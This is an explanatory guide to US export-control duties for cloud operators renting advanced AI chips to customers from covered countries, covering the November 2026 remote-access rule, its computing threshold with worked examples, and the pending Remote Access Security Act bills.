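# Export-control duties of cloud operators when remote access to AI chips needs a license

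## What the rules require now and what Congress may add

US export controls govern which American goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, to whom and for what use. For years they covered shipments of advanced AI chips but barely restricted renting them. A seller needed the US government's permission to send such a chip to a company in China, but a data center in Malaysia could usually let the same company use the same chip over the internet without permission. A new rule closed part of that gap on 19 November 2026. It applies to data centers outside the US that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The firms that run these data centers must now find out who owns their customers, which they previously had little legal reason to do. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would close more of the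 gap.

### The vocabulary of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the statute lets the government control three acts. An export sends an item out of the US, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country.

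A license is BIS's permission for a transaction. Whether a transaction needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. An end-use control is a rule that requires a license because of what the recipient will do with the item.

The EAR apply to advanced AI chips even outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the EAR still cover them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology or tools. A Malaysian company that buys these chips from a Singapore dealer therefore has duties under US law even if it has never dealt with an American firm.

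BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each a classification number. The two that matter most to a cloud operator are 3A090 and 4A090. 3A090 covers chips above set performance levels, including Nvidia's H200. 4A090 covers circuit boards and computers, including servers, that contain such chips.

The countries of concern, or "covered countries", are Macau and those in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the US arms-embargo list, which includes China (and, for export purposes, Hong Kong). A "covered customer" is a company that is headquartered in a covered country or whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership or control, is. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group is therefore a covered customer, but a Chinese citizen's company in Singapore with no parent company above it may not be.

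Several kinds of business can stand between a chip and the person using it:

- A large cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, rents out AI chips among hundreds of other services and usually has an export-compliance staff already.
- A neocloud is a younger sort of company whose main business is renting out AI chips, often in big blocks to a handful of customers.
- A reseller buys computing from an operator and sells it on. It knows the users, while the operator may know only the reseller.
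- A colocation landlord supplies the building, the power and the cooling. Its tenants own the machines, and it may never see a user account.

The example here is an invented Malaysian neocloud that runs 2,000 H200 chips at two networked sites. Customer A, a Singapore company that may have a Chinese parent, rents 600 of them. Customer B, a Shenzhen online retailer, rents 400 to run its product recommendations. Customer C, a reseller, rents 500 and does not name its users.

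### When renting was not exporting

BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it kept that view in later opinions, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received no chip and no controlled code or technology, so there was no export to license, and the cloud operator had few duties to find out who was using its service.

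The result was lopsided because the rules on buying chips were already strict. If customer A had a Chinese parent, any seller needed a license to supply it with 600 H200s for its own server room in Malaysia, but it could rent the same 600 from the nearby neocloud without one. Representative Bill Huizenga objected to this in the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

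Operators already had some duties then, and these remain. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in 2025 that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in covered countries. Freshfields adds that letting a foreign customer access controlled technology, such as restricted technical data, on a server can itself be an export. American staff may also need permission from BIS or the Treasury office that administers sanctions to support certain activities.

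### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed the new rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency collects comments and decides whether to revise it. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS did not draft it. The agency's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's official term for AI, and it appears throughout the rule.)

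The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a section to the EAR, § 744.24, that concerns cloud operators. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data center that will give covered customers, directly or indirectly, a significant volume of computing power. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. BIS will review applications case by case. Operators that served such customers before the rule came out have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies run, need no license, which may help customer B.

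The same document made three other changes. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company. Chip factories and packagers have fewer ways to show that a foreign designer's chip falls outside the controls. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights (the trained parameters) of some AI models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

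In the rule, BIS makes a series of assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with remote users from covered countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these assertions "contestable." An operator with such customers has reason to seek legal advice about past deployments as well as future ones.

### Who needs the license

The November 2026 rule requires a license for moving chips or changing their purpose, but not for renting as such. Its duties fall on whoever moves the chips or changes their purpose.

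An American supplier that ships H200s to the Malaysian neocloud, for example, is exporting. Under § 744.24, it needs a license if it knows that the neocloud will serve covered customers above the threshold, though it needs one for the shipment anyway because Malaysia is on the five-country list. If the chips come from a distributor in Taiwan, the distributor is reexporting and has the same duties.

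The EAR still apply after the chips are installed, because a new use within one country counts as an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied this concept to data centers. If the neocloud begins to give covered customers more computing than the threshold allows, that change of use is a transfer, and BIS says "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must apply for a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this is true whether or not the firm holding the chips took part in the original sale.

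One cluster can create duties for a chip seller, a distributor and an operator in turn. The customer is not the obvious license applicant, because it moves no chips. A colocation landlord is harder to classify, because it owns the data center but not the machines in it.

BIS probably chose this indirect approach because the statute covers only three acts, and the agency had advised since 2009 that selling computing time is none of them. Tying the license to the chip allowed the agency to act without a new law. A company challenging the rule in court might well attack the step that treats a new customer as a transfer of hardware.

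The construction does not cover rentals below the threshold. The old opinions still apply to those, which is why Wiley describes the earlier position as materially narrowed and not overturned. Data centers inside the US also appear to fall outside the control, because moving a chip from Texas to Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, although the preamble refers to data centers "wherever located". On that reading, a Shenzhen company can still rent a large cluster in Virginia without a license under § 744.24.

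### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill would add remote access as a fourth act covered by the statute and let BIS require a license for it. The duty would then arise each time a provider gave a regulated customer access, regardless of when the chips arrived or where they are. Neither version of the bill would create license requirements when signed. Freshfields stresses that BIS would first have to write regulations specifying the items, users and countries covered.

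Representative Mike Lawler of New York sponsors the House version, H.R. 2683. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains its text and floor debate. Senators David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The two bills share a title and much of their structure but differ on nearly every term that matters to a provider.

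| | H.R. 2683 (House) | S. 3519 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies (including foreign subsidiaries) and persons of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with Hong Kong and Macau |
| Where the user is | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the US, and not where the item is |
| Which items | Anything subject to the statute | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
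| Which services | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service only |
| Finding Commerce must make | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" to the same |
| Careless access | Included, but with no lower bar for criminal liability | No such wording |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

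The required finding determines how soon BIS could act. Under the House wording, a forecast is enough. The Senate wording seems to require something that has already happened, and the bill lists examples: training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, that attacks computer systems automatically or that evades human control by deception; gaining capabilities for offensive hacking; and running surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The list is not exhaustive, since "such as" comes before it. It is unclear how much proof "demonstrated" would require. One documented case might justify a control on a whole class of chips, or BIS might have to build a record for each. Baker McKenzie sees the need for a finding, even in the looser House text, as a sign that BIS may not control some cloud services.

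A provider could most easily escape the Senate version through its definition of cloud services. The bill covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents processors, storage and networks and installs its own software on them. It does not cover platform as a service, in which the provider manages the machines and the customer supplies only its own programs and data, or software as a service, in which the customer uses a finished application. BIS could therefore require a license if customer A rents 600 bare H200s and trains a model on them, but not if the neocloud offers the same chips through a managed training platform, though the resulting model might be identical. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objects to this exclusion in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* and recommends that the Senate add platform services, including managed machine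 learning.

The House text, by contrast, may be too broad, because it appears to cover software as a service and so could give BIS authority over access to American AI models themselves. IAPS links this to a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or release them to foreign nationals. The letter relied on rules about military intelligence and left unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export or release. Under H.R. 2683, a provider that both rents out chips and hosts models could face license requirements for both businesses.

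Both versions of the bill would cover data centers inside the US, because both depend on where the user is and neither exempts chips located in the US. Under either version, BIS could regulate the Shenzhen company renting chips in Virginia, which the November 2026 rule seems to miss. The Senate version excludes users who are in the US, but the House version does not, so its definition would include a foreign person in Seattle using a server in Virginia. For the large American cloud companies, coverage of domestic data centers may be the biggest difference between the bill and the present rule, which does not apply to those centers.

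The texts also differ on whom BIS would regulate and how much care it could demand. Most of the Senate amendments concern the "provision of" remote access, which suggests that BIS would regulate the provider. The House amendments concern remote access by a foreign person and add in several places that this includes providing it, so user and provider could both be liable. The House definition also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". It doesn't say whose state of mind counts, but a provider that skipped ordinary checks would probably have a weaker defense than under § 744.24, which applies only where the provider has knowledge. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* predicts more due diligence and customer verification in an industry that has worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not an export.

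The first regulations would likely be narrower than the House text allows. During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said the bill covered persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The Senate version has that limit, but the House bill did not. His example, a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center, is also close to what § 744.24 now controls.

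### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 2683 51 to 0, and the full House passed it on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate, where a 2024 version had stalled. Baker McKenzie doubted that the bill would get ordinary floor time there but thought it might pass by unanimous consent. The Senate has not passed it, so operators have no duties under it yet.

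The other route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill that Congress always eventually passes. Lawler tried this in June with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), which would have added the House text and a requirement for a yearly report on the Chinese military's use of AI to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Filing an amendment only puts it before the Rules Committee, which chooses what the House may vote on. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

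*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item of 15 July, named three chip bills that senators expected to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. Banks's own proposal on chip exports did address remote access. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), it would require the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing sales of less advanced AI chips, that exports will not help unauthorized parties gain remote access. This requirement would bind the department, not cloud operators.

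On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed, and Bloomberg expected the package within days. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Remote Access Security Act is not in the package if the other two bills are still the ones from July, but that is unconfirmed. Operators should search the final text for "remote access", because one section could turn the proposed duty below into a power that BIS can use immediately.

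### Duties as of 5 December 2026

| Duty | Who bears it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Get a license before supplying advanced chips to a covered customer, in any country | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | In force before November 2026 |
| Get a license where access to chips would knowingly support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a covered country | Exporters and transferors; in some cases US persons who give support | In force; BIS applied it to AI training in 2025 guidance |
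| Get a license before sending chips to a data center known to serve covered customers above the threshold | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Get a license before turning installed chips to that use | Owner, operator or other party making the transfer | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Check customers for direct or indirect ownership or control from covered countries | Data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters | In force since 19 November 2026 |
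| Get a license within 90 days to continue a covered service that predates the rule | Data center operator | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered groups | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Get a license to give remote access itself, including from US data centers | Cloud provider; under the House text perhaps the user too | Proposed; needs enactment and then BIS regulations |
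| Get a license under the worldwide system for chips and some model weights (AI Diffusion Rule) | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Withdrawn; BIS never enforced it |

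## Working out whether a service needs a license

Whether § 744.24 applies to a service depends on which chips the operator runs, which data center they are in, who uses them and how much computing those users get. An exception for recommender systems can exclude some of that computing from the total. The whole test has been in force since 19 November 2026. The proposed Remote Access Security Act contains no computing threshold, so if Congress passed it, BIS would have to decide whether to set one and at what level.

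A service outside § 744.24 can still need a license for other reasons. For instance, the controls on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction have no minimum amount of computing, so they can apply even to a small operator if it knows its customer is training models for either purpose.

### Which chips

The rule identifies chips by classification number and names no chipmaker (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026), so AMD's accelerators are as subject to it as Nvidia's. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c), everything in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and the software and technology for all of these.

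The .z items are easy to miss because an AI server may appear on an invoice as 5A992.z, with no mention of 3A090 or 4A090. Many servers have encryption or other features that put them under a different heading of the Commerce Control List, and the .z marks those that also reach the AI-chip performance levels. The legal-news site JD Supra lists other .z numbers in its account of an earlier rule, including 3A001.z, 4A003.z and 5A004.z. An operator should get each model's classification from its supplier rather than guess it from the product name.

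The H200 and AMD's MI325X remain on the control list, although recent policy may lead operators to think otherwise. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of both chips to China for a 25% fee, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. That made licenses easier to get, but the example operator's 2,000 H200s are all still covered items.

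Buying foreign-built machines does not remove the license requirement, because a covered American chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger system. The EAR's *de minimis* rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value (10% for a few destinations). But Morrison Foerster reports that reexporters and transferors cannot use those rules where there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

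The *de minimis* rule, which concerns how much of a product is American, is easily confused with the 12 million threshold for computing provided to covered customers, but has no bearing on it. A service below that threshold needs no license under § 744.24, no matter how much of its hardware is American.

### Which data center

The threshold applies to computing supplied from a single data center or from several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

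If the example operator's software can send a job to either of its sites and keeps copies of customers' data at both, the sites are linked. Two sites with a common owner and billing system, but separate job queues and storage, probably are not. A pair that copies data back and forth but never moves a job is harder to classify. The description joins its three functions with "and", which suggests that a pair must have all of them, but an operator would take a risk by relying on that one word. Large cloud companies have more at stake, since their regions share a private network and customers can often copy data between them. On a broad reading, a company's data centers across a continent might count as one.

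The boundaries also matter because the license requirement attaches to chips destined for a data center that serves covered customers above the threshold. Read literally, that includes chips that no covered customer will use. A supplier that knows a center is above the threshold would need a license to send another rack there, even if the rack is for a Japanese bank. This may be why Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest. Chips sent to a separate site for covered customers could still need a license, but this requirement would be limited to that site.

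### Who has access

Next, the operator has to identify its covered customers by finding each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes access broadly. The preamble to the rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a covered company.

Customer A has direct access because it logs in and runs its own programs. A neocloud can also supply access indirectly. For example, if customer C gives a company in Beijing access to 300 chips, the neocloud is indirectly supplying that company, although its only contract is with C.

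The word "for" seems to also cover computing done on another company's behalf. Suppose a Singapore contractor with no Chinese owner rents 800 H200s, trains a model that a Shenzhen company ordered, and sends it the finished weights. The Shenzhen company never had an account, so an operator that checks only who logs in would miss that the contractor did the computing for it.

It is harder to tell whether a finished AI service needs a license. A Japanese firm might run a chatbot on the neocloud's chips and sell it to thousands of businesses, some of them Chinese. Each question a Chinese business types uses a little of the neocloud's computing, so the business literally has indirect access. BIS says in the preamble that it aims to prevent computing at a level that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, so its aim covers more than training. But a business that pays for answers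 can't load its own model or decide what the chips do, and it would be odd to treat it as a renter of computing power. An operator that hosts a large service like this has good reason to ask BIS whether it needs a license.

Handing over the machines themselves falls under the older rule on supplying chips to covered customers, which dates from November 2023 and has no 12 million threshold. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that this rule still applies to covered customers' subsidiaries abroad. If customer A has a Chinese parent, delivering even one H200 to it requires a license, although renting it more than 700 does not.

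BIS announced the new rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, but the alignment is only partial. Because of this gap, the form of a contract also matters. A "rental" in which the customer takes possession of the servers in a locked cage looks more like a transfer of hardware, and no minimum applies to hardware transfers.

### How much computing

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The measure dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and its formula is:

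TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Data sheet figures already include this doubling, so the operator only has to multiply the listed trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

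Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the standard server version of the H200, but that figure assumes "sparsity", in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a set pattern. TPP uses the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, so the H200 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, the chip runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. An operator that used the advertised figure would get 31,664 per chip and conclude that 379 chips exceed the threshold, when it actually takes 758.

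The table applies the same arithmetic to Nvidia's published figures for several products.

| Product | 8-bit operations per second without sparsity (trillions) | TPP | Smallest number above 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H200 NVL (plug-in card) | 1,670.5 | 13,364 | 898 |
| H100 or H200 (SXM server version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (in an eight-chip server) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
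| GB200 NVL72 (rack of 72 chips) | 360,000 | 2,880,000 | 5 racks |

The exact model matters because the plug-in H200 is about 16% slower than the server version. Four full GB200 racks total 11.52 million, which is under the threshold, but a fifth would exceed it. As chips get faster, the threshold will allow fewer machines unless BIS raises it.

The threshold applies to the computing that covered customers can use. The example operator's 2,000 H200s total 31.7 million, but a data center of any size can stay below the threshold if its customers come from places that aren't covered.

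BIS calls the controlled quantity a "significant volume of computing power", but TPP measures speed, not volume. A covered customer that rents 700 H200s for a year stays under the threshold, while one that rents 1,500 for a week exceeds it despite getting about a twenty-fourth as much computing. For a customer that trains one large model over many months, the threshold limits the speed of training more than the total amount of computing.

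On-demand services are also difficult to assess because a customer's use rises and falls. If customer B usually runs 400 chips but its account lets it start 1,000, the cautious figure is 1,000, since the control concerns access. An operator can easily reduce that figure by lowering the account's limit.

### One customer or all of them together

The largest uncertainty in the test is whether the operator should compare each covered customer's computing with the 12 million threshold separately or total the computing of all its covered customers. BIS's descriptions support both readings. The preamble refers to computing supplied to "an entity" headquartered in a covered country when it introduces the new control, but to "companies" when it discusses data centers that change their use later.

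Outside accounts also differ on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes more than 12 million TPP going to "an entity", and EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) uses "a company". Morrison Foerster writes "companies". Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, applies the threshold to a data center that serves "companies" from the listed countries, which is closer to a combined count.

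The singular noun is weak evidence, because under American law the singular normally includes the plural. The rule's purpose favors counting chips by customer, because BIS wants to keep covered companies from training advanced models, and a company can train only on the chips it has. Thirty unrelated startups with 30 chips each cannot pool them just because they use the same building.

The structure of the rule suggests otherwise. The license is for chips going to a data center that does a certain thing, and the operator adds up computing across linked data centers, so the limit seems to apply to the facility. BIS has also written a per-customer limit before. An exception in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule allowed 26.9 million TPP a year "to any single ultimate consignee", according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. The descriptions of § 744.24 contain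 no such phrase. The word "aggregate" doesn't settle the matter either. In another provision from the 2025 rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces in an unofficial copy of the EAR, "aggregate" TPP covered the chips that a company owned together with its parents and subsidiaries.

That provision does suggest how BIS might treat corporate groups if it counts by customer. If each subsidiary were a separate customer, a Chinese group could rent 700 H200s through each of five subsidiaries and stay under the threshold every time. BIS would be very unlikely to accept that. On either reading, an operator should add up what a single group rents.

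Whether customers are counted together or separately matters most to large cloud companies. If 200 small covered customers in a region each rent one eight-chip H200 server, each has about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the threshold. Together they have 25.3 million, which exceeds the threshold, so the operator would need a license to serve businesses that pose almost no risk of the kind BIS describes. Counting them separately, however, would let an operator fill an entire data center with covered customers as long as no group rented more than 757 H200s.

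Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to calculate the total that counts toward it as key issues for comments on the rule. Until BIS answers, the combined total is safer to use. An operator that combines when it didn't have to will have filed an unnecessary application, whereas one that wrongly fails to combine could make an unlicensed transfer of every chip involved.

### When the answer changes

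Operators have to repeat the test because the control also applies to chips already installed. The most obvious times to do so are when they take on a new covered customer or an existing one expands from 700 H200s to 800. Less obviously, an operator can cross the threshold by networking two previously separate sites.

A customer can also become covered in the middle of a contract. Suppose a Chinese group buys a Singapore company that rents 800 H200s in Malaysia. From that day, the neocloud supplies a covered company above the threshold, even though the hardware hasn't changed. BIS's wording about a data center that "starts providing" such computing seems to cover this case. A lawyer could argue that selling shares in Singapore doesn't transfer chips in Malaysia. That is arguable, but an operator that learns of such a sale shouldn't rely on it.

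For services that were above the threshold when BIS published the rule, the 90-day transition period ends, by ordinary counting, on 17 February 2027. Operators that continue without a license after that "face future export restrictions". Under the preamble's wording, an application still pending at BIS on that date would not be enough. The transition period does not cover services that crossed the threshold after publication. A neocloud that supplied covered customers with 11 million TPP in October and 13 million in December was not yet providing a significant volume on the publication date, so it needed a license before it expanded. The separate 30-day allowance that Morrison Foerster mentions applies to certain shipments already in transit, not to services.

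### Recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what a person will want to see or buy next and ranks products, videos or posts accordingly. BIS exempts commercial systems because, according to the preamble, they do not pose the same threat to national security. EconoTimes reports that the exemption covers only computing used "exclusively" for such systems, and only when reporting requirements are met. Eligibility depends on the work the chips do, so being a retailer is not enough to qualify.

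Customer B, the Shenzhen retailer, looks like the kind of customer BIS meant to exempt, but its status is less clear if it also uses 50 of its 400 chips to train a language model that answers shoppers' questions. If the exemption applies to computing, the other 350 chips stay exempt and only 50 count, for about 0.8 million TPP. If it applies to the customer's rental as a whole, B loses the exemption and all 400 chips count. In EconoTimes' account, "exclusively" modifies computing, which favors the first reading. Keeping the two kinds of work on separate machines would help B. If all 400 chips instead rank products by day and train the language model at night, none is used exclusively for recommendations, and B has a poor case for the exemption on either reading.

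The boundary of the category is also unclear. Some recommender systems now contain language models, which read product descriptions or write recommendations in sentences. A retailer might train a large general model and at first use it only to rank shoes. The computing would then serve a recommender system, but the model could do many other things. Advertising is another doubtful case, because choosing which advertisement to show a shopper is much the same task as choosing which product to show, but generating the advertisement's text and pictures is not. Telling such workloads apart in practice is a problem for the operator's checks after the service starts.

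A further question is whether exempt computing counts toward the threshold. Suppose customer B qualifies for the exemption and customer A has a Chinese parent. If B's 6.3 million is excluded, the neocloud counts only A's 9.5 million and needs no license. If B's computing still counts, the total is 15.8 million and the neocloud needs a license to serve A. Excluding it makes more sense, because BIS gave the exemption to systems in which it sees no comparable threat, and B's shoe rankings should not make A's training run more dangerous.

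### The example operator's totals

The Malaysian neocloud's H200s are covered chips, and its two sites are linked if they share work and data as described above. The three customers' shares are:

| Customers counted | H200s | Aggregate TPP | Above 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 9,499,200 | No |
| B | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| C | 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| A and B | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | Yes |
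| A and C | 1,100 | 17,415,200 | Yes |
| B and C | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 1,500 | 23,748,000 | Yes |

If the threshold applies to each customer separately, the neocloud appears to need no license under § 744.24, because no customer rents 758 chips. But C does not name its users, who may include other subsidiaries of A's parent. A corporate group with A's 600 chips and at least 158 of C's would cross the threshold by itself.

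On the combined reading, the total stays within the threshold if only one of the three counts, but any two together exceed it. A counts if its ultimate parent is Chinese. B is certainly a covered customer and counts unless it does only recommender work and the reporting is in order. C counts to the extent that its users are covered. If A counts, 158 of C's 500 chips are enough to exceed the threshold.

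Separating the two sites would help only in some cases. If C's users are all from elsewhere, the neocloud could put A at one site and B at the other, and each site would stay below 12 million even if both customers count. If all three customers count in full, two of them have to share a site, and any two together exceed the threshold. Splitting one customer between the sites could in theory keep both under the threshold, but each site can hold at most 757 H200s for covered customers. With 1,500 already rented, the neocloud would have room for only 14 more.

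## Finding a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent

A cloud operator has to locate two headquarters for every company that rents its chips, the customer's own and its ultimate parent's. Customer A, for example, adds 9.5 million TPP to the neocloud's total if its ultimate parent is Chinese, but may add nothing otherwise. This test has applied since 19 November 2026 to existing customers as well as new ones, so many operators now have to question companies they have served for years.

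The data in a cloud operator's billing system doesn't establish where a customer is headquartered or who ultimately owns it. A company can incorporate where it has no employees. Its billing address may belong to another firm. BIS's *Guidance for Non-U.S. Corporate Service Providers* (2024) covers firms that only keep clients' accounts or take in their mail, but whose address those clients use as their registered place of business and sometimes for billing or shipping. A network address shows where a connection appears to enter the internet, which a customer can change by using a relay server in Singapore, for example. Even a user's true location doesn't identify the customer's owner, since a Shenzhen group's engineers may work in Kuala Lumpur and a Japanese bank's employee may log in from a Shanghai hotel.

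### What BIS has published on the two terms

BIS introduced the test in its October 2023 chip rule. Under that rule, BIS presumed approval of applications to send chips to newly controlled countries outside the arms-embargo group, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a covered country. Two months later, in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the agency applied the same wording to a license exception and added that it covers such companies "wherever located".

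Neither those answers nor BIS's May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries abroad, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, defines "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". The preamble to the November 2026 rule also uses both terms. The rule amends part 772 of the EAR, which contains the regulations' definitions, so an operator should check there before relying on the terms' ordinary meaning.

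In ordinary use, a headquarters is the place from which senior managers run a company. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), which placed a company's principal place of business where its officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. An office used only for board meetings doesn't qualify. The case was about which courts can hear a lawsuit, so it doesn't bind BIS here, but it suggests collecting evidence of where the chief executive and chief financial officer work, where they approve budgets, and who gives the staff instructions.

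A foreign group's Chinese subsidiary is harder to classify. Suppose a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary opens an account. It is a separate company with its own managers in Shanghai, so it could count as headquartered in China even though its parent is German. But in 2023 BIS answered a question about a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S." and accepted that description. This suggests that BIS looks to the headquarters of the whole business, though the evidence is weak because the question was about repairs to chipmaking equipment. An operator that wants to rent more than 757 H200s to such a subsidiary should ask BIS first.

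To find the ultimate parent, the operator goes up the chain of control from the customer until it reaches a company that no other company controls. A parent usually holds more than half of the votes, but it can also have control in other ways, and BIS's guidance gives no percentage. The rule's full term is "ultimate parent company", so an individual who owns a business directly is not its parent.

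The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires operators to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in" covered countries. This duty is broader than the license test. For example, an operator has to look for a Beijing investor's 10% stake in a customer, even though that stake alone doesn't make the customer covered. If the operator finds such a stake, it must ask what rights come with the shares.

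Operators also need a current list of covered countries. Under a footnote to Country Group D:5, the State Department's arms-embargo list controls wherever the two lists differ. They differed in December 2023, when BIS explained that Cyprus was still on its printed list but no longer counted as a D:5 country.

### When an individual's nationality matters

Under § 744.24, the citizenship of a customer's owners, managers and engineers does not determine whether the customer is covered. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns a company and manages it there, the company has no parent and its headquarters is in Singapore, so it is not a covered customer. If the owner instead lives in Shenzhen and runs the company from home, its real headquarters may well be in Shenzhen. In that case, the owner's location is evidence of where the company is headquartered.

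The rule is hard to apply to a person who rents chips in their own name, because a person has no headquarters. This should seldom happen above the threshold. An individual who wants to rent 758 H200s is probably acting for a company, and the operator should find out which one.

Nationality does matter under other rules. The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both parties are in the United States. An operator that keeps restricted technical files therefore needs to know the citizenship and permanent residence of everyone who can open them. It also needs to know which of its staff are American, because they may need their own authorization. Sanctions lists also include individuals. If Congress passed the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, which covers "persons" of four countries, BIS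 would have to decide how much nationality matters for remote access itself.

Cloud operators are not justified in guessing a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent from a surname. Doing so would wrongly flag a Singapore-headquartered company with a Chinese founder, miss a Shenzhen group that appoints a British director, and break discrimination law in some countries.

### Tracing the ownership

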